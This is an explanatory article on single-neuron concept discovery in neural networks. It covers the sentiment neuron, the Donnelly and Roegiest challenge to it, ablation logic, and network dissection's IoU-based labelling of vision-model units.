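# Single-neuron concept discovery, from the sentiment neuron to GAN dissection

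## What does it mean for one unit to represent a concept?

Single-neuron concept discovery is the search for individual units inside neural networks whose activity matches something people can name, such as trees in a photograph or praise in a product review. The best-known results date from 2017 to 2020. Researchers at OpenAI found one unit that tracked the sentiment of reviews in a network trained only to predict the next character of text. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a method they call network dissection to match the units of vision networks to visual concepts. They also made trees shrink or vanish from computer-generated pictures of churches by switching off 20 units. Nobody had given these networks labels for sentiment or trees. These results don't settle whether single units are the right place to look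 for concepts, and much of the field later came to prefer combinations of units.

### Units, layers and feature maps

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. The first layer receives numbers that describe the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and each later layer computes new numbers from those in the layer before it. A unit (or neuron) is one of the variables in a layer, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The designers choose the number of units, but not what the inner ones respond to.

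Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, apply the same small filter at every position of a picture. Each unit of a convolutional layer therefore produces a grid of values, called its feature map. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a network whose last convolutional layer has 256 units, each with a map of 13 by 13 values. A researcher can stretch such a map over the original picture to see where the unit is active, then compare that region with the location of, for example, the trees in the picture.

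### Units as directions

A layer with 256 units produces 256 activations for each input (at each position, if the layer is convolutional). These are the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, and we compute its value by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products. A single unit is the direction that puts all the weight on one axis.

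A layer's units are only a few of the infinitely many directions in its activation space, but they are much easier to search. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a researcher can go through a layer's units one by one using only the network itself, while finding any other direction takes an extra tool such as a trained classifier. They add that the features that matter to a network's behaviour may not line up with its units.

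*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes starting with a concept and looking for a matching unit from starting with a unit and looking for a concept that describes its inputs. The starting point matters because the two searches can give different matches. The best unit for "tree" may also respond to hedges, and the best label for a unit may be a concept that a dozen other units match just as well.

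### Local and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the classic account of how concepts could map onto units. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit, while in a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. Local representations are easy for people to read, but Hinton and his colleagues argued for distributed ones, largely on grounds of efficiency.

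Suppose a layer of on/off units has to encode the position of a point in a space of *k* dimensions. A local code cuts the space into small separate zones with one unit for each, and its accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of the number of units. Now let the zones be large and overlapping, so that every point lies in many of them. As the point moves along a line, the code changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone. The line crosses every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it, so for *n* zones of radius *r* the accuracy *a* follows

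*a* ∝ *n* *r*^(*k*−1).

With six dimensions, doubling the radius of each unit's zone makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit on its own locates a point less precisely. The advantage disappears when many points are present at once, because each large zone contains several of them and they can no longer be distinguished from the pattern of active units.

Distributed codes also generalise without an added mechanism. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, changing the weights to record that chimpanzees like onions also makes the network more likely to predict that gorillas do. Local codes have limited capacity, because a layer with more independent concepts than units cannot give each concept its own perpendicular axis. One way around this limit is superposition, which stores more concepts than units along slightly overlapping directions.

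Whether a code is local or distributed depends on which concepts the researcher considers, because distributed representation is defined, in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, as a many-to-many relationship between concepts and neurons. For example, a unit that is active whenever a point lies within a large circle is a local code for "the point is somewhere in this circle" and a small part of a distributed code for the point's exact position. A unit that seems to respond to a mixture of concepts may therefore be a clean detector of a single concept missing from the researcher's list.

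### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

"This unit represents windows" can mean that the unit is more active when there is a window (correlation). It can mean that the unit alone is enough to tell whether there is a window, or that turning it up is enough to make one appear (sufficiency). Or it can mean that the network cannot recognize or generate windows without it (necessity).

A unit's activation can predict whether a concept will appear in a network's output even when the network doesn't need that unit to produce the concept. Bau and colleagues examined unit 314 in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. A simple threshold on the unit's activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window. Yet the network often generates large windows while unit 314 is inactive, so the unit isn't necessary for them, and other units can presumably produce them.

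Even if a unit detects a concept accurately, the network may not use that unit. Unit 150 of a scene classifier separates airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) on a dataset the classifier wasn't trained on. Its activation could still be a by-product of earlier layers that affect the network's answer by some other route. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) state in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that decoding a concept from a layer shows only an association, and that a claim about effects needs an intervention. For single units, the usual interventions are ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero or its average, and insertion, which forces it to a high value.

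An intervention can show that a component is sufficient for a behaviour without showing that it is necessary, and vice versa. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a component C. If C needs both inputs, removing A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in a broken network does not repair it. If C needs only one, restoring A repairs the behaviour, but removing A has no effect as long as B works. Something close to the second case occurs in language models, where backup components can take over when researchers disable the main one. In one study that the paper cites, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

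An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a unit is unused, because several neurons may carry copies of a property that the network needs. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point about image networks. An ablation that does change something is better evidence but not conclusive, because the unit may rarely be zero and the unusual state may itself cause the damage. For a group of components that together produce a behaviour, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks that restoring their activity bring the behaviour back, that ablating them destroy it, and that both effects hold on new examples.

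### A layer with two units

Suppose a layer has two units, both at zero when a picture contains no tree, and the network represents "tree" with the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. When a tree appears, unit 1 rises to 0.8 and unit 2 to 0.6. Projecting these values onto the same direction gives a reading of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. The table shows what happens to this reading, and to the reading along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8), when someone sets a unit by hand.

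| State of the layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading along "tree" | Reading along the perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree present | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tree present, unit 1 set to zero | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Tree present, unit 2 set to zero | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| No tree, unit 1 forced to 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.75 |

Both units correlate with trees, and a researcher who inspected them one at a time would correctly report two tree units. Zeroing unit 1 leaves a reading of 0.36, which weakens the concept but doesn't remove it. The visible effect depends on the next layer. If that layer responds to any reading above 0.3, the ablation seems to do nothing and unit 1 seems dispensable. If the threshold is 0.5, the tree disappears and unit 1 seems necessary.

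Forcing unit 1 to 1.25 inserts the concept, in that it produces the full tree reading even if unit 2 contributes nothing. But it also moves the layer's activation by −0.75 along the perpendicular, and if the network represents another concept along that direction, the edit disturbs that concept too. Moving the activation along (0.8, 0.6) would avoid this side effect.

If a unit has weight *w* in a direction of length 1, zeroing it removes a fraction *w*² of the reading, however many units the direction includes. For a concept spread evenly over 100 units, each weight is 0.1, so zeroing one unit removes 1% of the reading.

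### Early finds in brains and networks

Before 2017, several groups had already matched single units to concepts by recording activity without changing it. The idea came from neuroscience, where a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from 993 units in eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. (A unit here is one neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate.) Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to varied pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The researchers declined to call these grandmother cells. Some units responded to more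 than one person, and a half-hour session with about 90 pictures covers a tiny part of what a patient can recognise. Finding a picture that activates a cell so quickly also suggests that several others would activate it. Their "Jennifer Aniston" unit also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*.

Artificial networks offered a cleaner test, because researchers could record every unit. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network to reconstruct frames from 10 million YouTube videos, without labels. Its best unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face"; the best units for cat faces and human bodies reached about 75% and 77%. The team chose the units and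 thresholds using the test images, which inflates these figures, but the best unit in the same network before training reached only 67.0% on faces. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied networks that read *War and Peace* or the Linux source code one character at a time and carried information forward in memory cells. One cell stayed on inside quotation marks, in one example for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. Other cells tracked the length of a line or the brackets after an "if". The evidence was text coloured by activation, and *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017) objected that such inspection rarely supports definite or quantitative conclusions and becomes less useful as networks grow.

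Zhou and colleagues came closest to a systematic survey. Their network sorted photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, and was trained without object labels. For each unit, they showed paid online workers the 60 image regions that activated it most and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. About 60% of the units in each layer passed a threshold of 75% fitting images. Several units could detect the same kind of object. In the last convolutional stage, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people, and six detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This hints that the detectors contribute to the classification, but a correlation cannot establish that. Of the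 256 units in that stage, 115 detected no object. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that networks trained on pictures of single objects use a distributed code, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that their network combined object detectors with another code, perhaps one based on textures or parts.

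## How was the sentiment neuron found, and how much did it hold?

Unlike the groups behind the earlier finds, the three OpenAI researchers who discovered the sentiment neuron set its value by hand as well as recording it. The network tended to write favourable reviews when they fixed the value high and unfavourable ones when they fixed it low.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) were not looking for a single unit when they began the work reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They were testing whether a network could learn useful features of sentences from unlabelled text. Earlier attempts had done worse than networks trained directly on labelled examples, and Radford and colleagues suspected that the choice of training text partly explained this. Skip-thought vectors, for example, had been trained on novels but tested partly on reviews of consumer goods.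 Radford and colleagues therefore chose sentiment as their test case and trained on reviews.

### A month of predicting the next byte

The training text consisted of 82 million Amazon product reviews written between 1996 and 2014, about 38 billion bytes. In English text, a byte is nearly always one character. The network's only task was to predict each byte from the bytes before it. There was no obvious reason to expect such a low-level task to lead a network to represent anything as abstract as an opinion.

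The network was a form of long short-term memory, or LSTM, a design in which every unit has a memory cell that carries a value from one step to the next. For one unit at step *t*, the standard rules are

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ *C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ *C̃*ₜ and *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ tanh(*C*ₜ).

Here *C* is the value in the cell, *C̃* is a candidate for a new value, and *h* is the unit's output. The gates *f*, *i* and *o* lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old value the cell keeps, how much of the candidate it adds, and how much it outputs. At each step, the network computes the gates and the candidate from the current byte and the previous outputs of all the units. A cell holds its value while *f* stays near 1 and *i* stays near 0.

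Radford and colleagues used a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current byte also determines how the previous outputs feed into the new state. In trial runs it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM. They gave it a single layer of 4,096 units and trained it for one pass through the reviews, which took about a month on four graphics processors. By the end it reached 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 0.46 for the correct next byte.

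### Why the L1 penalty exposed one unit

To test what the network had learned, the team froze it, ran it over a labelled text and kept the final value of each memory cell, squashed by the tanh function into the range from −1 to 1. Every text thus became a list of 4,096 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄₀₉₆. A logistic regression then learned to predict the label from this list. It gives each unit a weight *w* and estimates the probability that a text is positive as

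*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)).

With thousands of weights and few labelled texts, such a classifier easily fits chance patterns in its training examples. The usual remedy is a penalty on the weights. The L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares, and the L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. Earlier work of this kind had used L2. Radford and colleagues switched to L1 for text classification only because it performed better when labels were scarce.

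The two penalties treat overlapping units differently. Suppose two units both signal sentiment, the first twice as strongly as the second, and their combined effect on the classifier must be 2, so that 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. The L2 penalty is smallest when *w*₁ = 0.8 and *w*₂ = 0.4, which gives 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Using the first unit alone gives 1, so L2 keeps both units. Under L1, the shared solution has a penalty of 1.2 and the first unit alone has a penalty of 1, so the second unit gets a weight of exactly zero.

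OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that, with the L1 penalty, the classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units". When the researchers examined those units, one stood out.

The L1 penalty made the unit easy to find but could not have created it. If the network had spread sentiment evenly over 100 units, no penalty could have made any single unit accurate on its own. But a weight of zero is poor evidence that a unit carries no sentiment, because L1 discards the weaker of two overlapping units even when that unit would predict sentiment fairly well by itself.

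### How accurate the unit and the network were

The main benchmark was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. In the version where each sentence is either positive or negative, the classifier on all 4,096 units reached 91.8%, compared with the previous best of 90.2% from a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI, the classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match one well-known kind of network trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the previous record.

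Radford and colleagues tested the single unit alone on IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews. A histogram of its final values showed two humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A simple threshold between them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier that used every unit. Radford and colleagues inferred from this 0.58-point gap that the single unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained. The single unit also beat a strong conventional method based on short word sequences (91.87%), but not the best system of the time (94.09%).

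The unit's value behaves like a running estimate of sentiment, changing with each character and jumping at words such as "best" or "horrendous". It can also jump at the end of a phrase, so it does more than add up the tone of individual words. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", OpenAI's post describes a negative step after "lost" and a larger one at the end of the sentence, although the last three words express no opinion.

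These results depended heavily on how similar the test text was to Amazon reviews. The network's features worked best on short product and film reviews. They gave no clear advantage in telling subjective from objective sentences, and they worked poorly for judging how close two image captions are in meaning.

Accuracy was also limited on a set of 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses. It levelled off after about ten labelled examples, then rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, just below the 95.64% that a linear classifier achieved by counting words and short phrases. One would expect such a flat curve if most of the accuracy came from a simple readout of a few units, because ten examples would be enough to find the threshold and further examples would change it little. Radford and colleagues suggested that features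 learned from product reviews miss things that matter to Yelp's users, such as hospitality and location. They also thought that the network gave too much weight to the last few sentences of a long text.

### Writing with the unit held fixed

A network that predicts the next byte can also generate text by choosing a byte from its predictions, taking that byte as input and repeating. Radford and colleagues had the network generate text while they held the sentiment unit's output at +1 or −1 at every step. The formula for *h* above keeps an LSTM unit's output strictly between −1 and +1, so these fixed values were slightly more extreme than any the unit could produce on its own.

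The paper prints five samples of each kind. The positive ones are full of praise ("Best hammock ever!"). The negative ones all contain a complaint, but three of the five open with something favourable, such as "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training text contains more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

This insertion showed that the unit's value affects what the network writes, but the strength of the effect is hard to judge from ten samples. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) later measured it in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They used a network of the same type and size to generate 20,000 new reviews for each dataset, starting from real ones. A separate classifier with about 96% accuracy then judged whether each new review kept the original's sentiment.

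When Adelani and colleagues fixed the unit at the matching value, the share of generated Amazon reviews that kept the sentiment rose from 63.2% to 70.7%. Fixing it made almost no difference for Yelp reviews (70.1% with the unit fixed, 71.0% without). About three in ten Amazon reviews still failed to keep the sentiment with the unit held at its limit, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's description of the unit as a "direct dial" for sentiment. However, Adelani and colleagues used their own copy of the network, whose unit may have been weaker than the original.

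### Why a single unit, and whether it returns

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why sentiment ended up in a single neuron, and offered two partial answers. Sentiment is useful for predicting the text of a review because it affects word choice throughout. The LSTM's gates also act on each cell separately, which may favour representations that line up with single units.

The second suggestion fits the network's task, since a reviewer's opinion remains relevant for hundreds of characters. Storing it in one cell requires only one forget gate to stay open, while spreading it across 100 cells requires 100 gates to act in step. In an architecture like this, the unit axes form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network's operations treat differently from other directions.

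Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues found this kind of storage in a network trained on Wikipedia (*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, 2019). One of its units stored the information that the subject of a sentence was singular. The unit's input gate opened for a singular subject and was nearly closed by the time another noun appeared, its forget gate preserved the stored value, and its output gate opened when the verb was due. They called units of this kind "grandmother" cells and counted the sentiment neuron as another example.

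If the architecture encourages such units, a new network trained on the same text should develop one too. The version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* submitted to a 2018 conference describes a second network with nearly the same set-up. The second network's best unit, chosen on separate validation data, reached 92.42% on IMDB, compared with 92.30% for the original.

Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) at the chip maker NVIDIA independently reproduced the experiment in *Large Scale Language Modeling*. They trained a network of the same size on the same reviews, using 128 processors to cut the time from a month to four hours. In their successful runs, classifiers using all the units scored 90.1% to 91.5% on the Treebank and 90.4% to 92.7% on IMDB.

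A run with a badly set learning rate ended at 1.28 bits per character and 79.4% accuracy on the Treebank, and another less successful run ended at 1.48 bits and 65.4%. A network twice the size reached 1.04 bits and 93.8%. The network thus seems to learn more about sentiment as it gets better at prediction. These figures all come from classifiers that used every unit, so we can't tell from them whether a single unit improved at the same rate.

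In NVIDIA's reproduction, the sentiment unit had the opposite polarity, so positive reviews pushed its value down. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found the same reversal in a copy they trained. Reversing the sign of an LSTM unit's candidate value and of every weight applied to its output leaves the network's predictions unchanged, because tanh(−*C*) = −tanh(*C*). The unit's sign therefore depends on the starting weights and other accidents of training.

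They also determine which of the 4,096 positions the unit occupies, since renumbering the units changes nothing either. Rotating the whole space of activations, however, would mix cells that have different gates, and in general the result would no longer be an LSTM that computes the same thing. If the gates favour single axes, one would therefore expect a reproducible unit with an unpredictable sign and position.

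### Deleting the unit from the classifier

At an information retrieval conference in April 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest of Kira Systems presented the most direct challenge to the sentiment neuron. They used OpenAI's published network to train three versions of the classifier: one on all the units, one on all except the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives each version's accuracy on four sets of reviews.

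| Test set | All 4,096 units | Sentiment unit deleted | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment neuron, accuracy fell by at most 0.66 percentage points, which shows that a classifier can do without it. On the Treebank, accuracy rose by 0.11 points. They tested on a fifth of the data, roughly 2,000 Treebank sentences, so the gain amounts to about two sentences. That is too few to support their conclusion that the neuron can hinder classification.

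They then trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random groups of 100 units. The accuracies formed roughly a bell curve, with the sentiment unit's 88.52% in the lower tail, so most groups did better than the sentiment unit alone. The sentiment unit itself can explain few of these results, because a random group of 100 out of 4,096 units includes it only 2.4% of the time.

In a further test they removed units one by one, starting with those that had the highest weights in the full classifier. Accuracy stayed above the sentiment unit's level until only about 100 units remained, and then it collapsed. This looks even more striking than the result from the random draws, since the last 100 units should be the least useful. But the random draws are safer evidence, because the paper doesn't specify whether the ranking ignored the sign of the weights. If the ranking took sign into account, the remaining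 units would include some with large negative weights, which are as informative as those with large positive ones.

The comparison is also a little uneven, because a classifier on 100 units has 100 weights to adjust, while a classifier on the sentiment unit has only one. It is still remarkable that one unit performs nearly as well as 100. Donnelly and Roegiest agree that the network contains a strongly predictive neuron, but they reject the claim that this neuron holds nearly all of the sentiment information.

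### How both results can be true

Radford and colleagues found that adding the other units to the sentiment unit improved the result on IMDB by 0.58 points. Donnelly and Roegiest found that adding the sentiment unit to the others improved it by 0.51 points. The two findings are consistent, and both gains are small because the sentiment unit and the rest of the layer contain much the same information.

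A group of weak units can match the accuracy of one strong unit. Suppose a unit's activation equals +*d* for a positive text and −*d* for a negative one, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at zero then classifies the text correctly with probability Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise is independent across units, applying the same threshold to the average of *n* such units gives the correct answer with probability Φ(√*n* · *d*).

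For *d* = 0.12, one unit is right 55% of the time, which is so close to chance that someone inspecting units one at a time would overlook every one of them. A hundred of them together are right 88.5% of the time, or Φ(1.2), which happens to match the sentiment unit's accuracy on the Treebank.

The real units are not independent. If they were, all 4,096 together would almost never be wrong (√4,096 × 0.12 is 7.7, and Φ(7.7) is practically 1), but the full classifier reaches only about 92% accuracy. Many of the units must be wrong on the same texts, presumably those whose sentiment the network failed to detect at all. In one sentence that Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers misclassified, a reviewer imagines Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and others thrown into a blender.

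Using only the sentiment unit loses less accuracy on long reviews than on short ones. On IMDB, using it instead of all the units raises the error rate from 7.7% to 8.5% in Donnelly and Roegiest's figures, or by about a tenth. On the Treebank, the error rate rises from 8.2% to 11.5%, or by about two fifths. A long review usually repeats its verdict in several ways, so a single running estimate has many chances to detect it. The verdict in a single sentence may depend on one contrast or ironic phrase, where the other units add information that the sentiment unit misses.

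"Almost all" therefore fairly described what the unit can do by itself on IMDB but overstated what it can do on the Treebank. It was wrong for both datasets as a claim about where the network stores sentiment.

### What one added word did

If the unit is a running estimate, its final value should depend heavily on the end of the text. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test example. On the Treebank, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. About half the sentences are positive, so calling every sentence positive would have done almost as well. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered accuracy to 72.16%.

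Adding one word had little effect on IMDB, where accuracy was still 91.16% with "Wonderful" added. But IMDB reviews are roughly ten times as long, and adding ten words reduced accuracy to 50.30%.

The weakness comes from how the classifier reads the network. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each cell's value over the whole text, instead of using only its last value, "Wonderful" did not lower accuracy on the Treebank (89.13%, compared with 88.03% for the unaltered sentences). Averaging was somewhat less accurate than using the final value on short texts and slightly more accurate on IMDB. It also spread the classifier's weight over more influential units, so how sharply one unit stands out depends partly on how the researcher summarises the activations.

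The test is a little harsh, because the added word changes what the text says. A reader who saw "Wonderful" after a damning sentence might suspect sarcasm, but could hardly be sure. Still, the collapse is much too large for this ambiguity to explain all of it. The collapse also means that the sentiment unit's value at the end of a review reflects the tone of the latest passage more than that of the whole review.

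### What deletion leaves untested

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit's final value from the classifier's input but left the unit intact in the network. At every step, its output still helped set the gates and candidate values of all the other units. By the end of a review, those units may contain information that passed through the sentiment unit, and deleting its final value doesn't remove that information.

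The test also does not show whether the network relies on the unit to predict the next byte. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raise the same objection to methods that rank neurons with an external classifier, because these methods focus on information that a model encodes but may not use.

Lakretz and colleagues instead ablated units inside a running network to study how it tracks grammatical number. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn while the network chose between verb forms in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the subject is plural but the noun just before the verb is singular. Zeroing one unit cut accuracy on such sentences from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. Zeroing a second unit cut accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural.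 No other unit had a comparable effect.

Yet for several words after the subject, a linear classifier could also read the subject's grammatical number from the remaining units, without these two. A researcher who tested at that point by deleting inputs from a classifier would have judged both units dispensable. But the other units tracked the most recent noun, so they did not help once a second noun came between the subject and the verb. When nothing separated the subject from the verb, the network performed well without either unit.

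Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest ran the equivalent test on the sentiment neuron, which would be to hold it at zero and measure how much worse the network predicts reviews, especially late in a long one. The closest is the generation test, which shows that raising or lowering the unit influences the output, but not whether the network needs the unit. The redundancy that Donnelly and Roegiest found may also help explain why the negative samples were mixed. With one unit held at −1, the many other units that carry sentiment could still change with the text the network had just written, so a sentence of praise could still lead to more praise.

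### From the sentiment neuron to GPT

The work had its greatest influence through its training method. In June 2018 OpenAI announced the model now known as the first GPT, and wrote that it had developed the approach "following our sentiment neuron work". OpenAI had concluded from that work that a network trained on enough unlabelled text can learn surprisingly useful features, and it now wanted to know whether one such network could serve many tasks.

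The new model was a transformer, which lacks the LSTM's memory cells. Instead of freezing the network and training a classifier on its activations, OpenAI now adjusted the whole network to each task with a smaller set of labelled examples. OpenAI said the approach built on earlier work by other groups, which trained an LSTM on unlabelled text and then adjusted it to classify documents. It described the approach as an extension of ULMFiT, a more recent method from another group.

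The first GPT scored 91.3% on the Treebank sentiment task, slightly below the 91.8% from 2017 and behind the best result by then, 93.2%. But it had been trained on a few thousand books, and Radford and colleagues had thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. Adjusting the network to the task evidently made up for much of the mismatch between books and reviews.

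The model could also classify sentiment without labelled examples. OpenAI added "very" after a sentence and checked whether the network predicted "positive" or "negative" as the more likely next word, which gave the right answer about 80% of the time. This method uses only the network's predictions, so it doesn't require knowing which units are involved. Researchers who later looked for sentiment inside transformers described it as a direction across many units.

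## How does network dissection name the units of a vision model?

Researchers found the sentiment neuron by looking closely at a few units that a classifier had singled out. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues paid workers to name the units of vision models one at a time, which is impractical when a layer has thousands of units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a collection of pictures in which people had already outlined and labelled concepts. For each unit, a program finds where in the pictures the unit is most active, compares those regions with the outlines of every labelled concept, and names the unit after the concept whose outlines match those regions best.

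### From feature map to label

Bau and colleagues merged five existing image datasets into one called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to single pixels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. Texture and scene labels apply to a whole image.

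The program runs all the pictures through a finished network and records each unit's feature map. For unit *k*, it then finds the threshold *T*ₖ that the unit's activation *a*ₖ exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures:

*P*(*a*ₖ > *T*ₖ) = 0.005.

Feature maps are much coarser than pictures, so the program enlarges each map to the size of the labels, filling the gaps by interpolation. It marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. For picture *x*, this gives a mask *M*ₖ(*x*) for the unit, and the labels give a mask *L*꜀(*x*) for concept *c*. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

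IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|.

The bars denote the number of pixels. The sums include only pictures with labels in the same category as *c*, because a picture without texture labels, for example, may still contain stripes.

Network dissection gives each unit the label with the highest IoU and counts the unit as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04. Since several units can detect the same concept, Bau and colleagues compare layers by how many different concepts their units detect, a count they call the number of unique detectors.

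### How loose a match of 0.04 is

Suppose the collection has 1,000 pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels in all. A unit's mask covers 0.5% of them, or 50,000 pixels. Lamps cover 80,000 pixels, 5,000 of which are also in the mask. The union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 5,000 = 125,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000 / 125,000 = 0.04.

This unit sits exactly at the cut-off, but 90% of its active area lies outside any lamp, and it misses 94% of the lamp pixels. It still does far better than chance, since a mask of the same size scattered randomly over the pictures would hit about 400 lamp pixels and score 0.003. Choosing the best of 1,197 concepts makes lucky matches more likely, but luck cannot explain most of the detectors, because 80% of the unique detectors disappear when random directions replace the units.

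Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that Bau and colleagues never explain their IoU cut-off of 0.04, and that even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 30%. The cut-off is low, but IoU is a strict measure. Two regions of equal size that share 46% of their area score only 0.30. In later work, Bau and colleagues used a network that other researchers had trained specifically to outline things in pictures, and its average IoU on objects was 23.4%.

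The small masks also limit the scores. In the example, a perfect lamp unit would score 50,000 / 80,000 = 0.625, because its mask is too small to cover every lamp. In general, if a concept covers a fraction *p* of the pictures and *p* is above 0.005, the best possible score is about 0.005/*p*. Broden's eleven colours share all the pixels, so an average colour covers 9% of them and no unit can score much above 0.055 for it. A concept that covers more than an eighth of the area cannot reach the 0.04 cut-off. The cut-off is therefore much stricter for colours than for lamps.

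Bau and colleagues found that using other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked, so their comparisons between networks are more reliable than any single count.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. AlexNet is an early image network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5). Paid raters saw 15 pictures for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people. The test covered only units for which raters had already confirmed a description written by a person.

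| Layer | Units tested | Human labels judged descriptive | Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138, so network dissection gave a confirmed label to roughly 54% of the whole layer.

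*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same project, breaks the ratings down by type of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 86% of the dissection labels for scene units and 75% for object units. For texture units, they accepted only 39% of the dissection labels, compared with 96% of the human labels. Some of the gap is due to word choice more than a failure to find the pattern. For example, the program labeled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

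### Which networks have object detectors

Colours and textures dominate the early layers of AlexNet, while objects and parts appear mostly in the late ones. People's descriptions of the units show the same shift. At conv1, people named a colour for 36 of the 57 units and an object for two. At conv5, they named an object for 114 of the 194 units.

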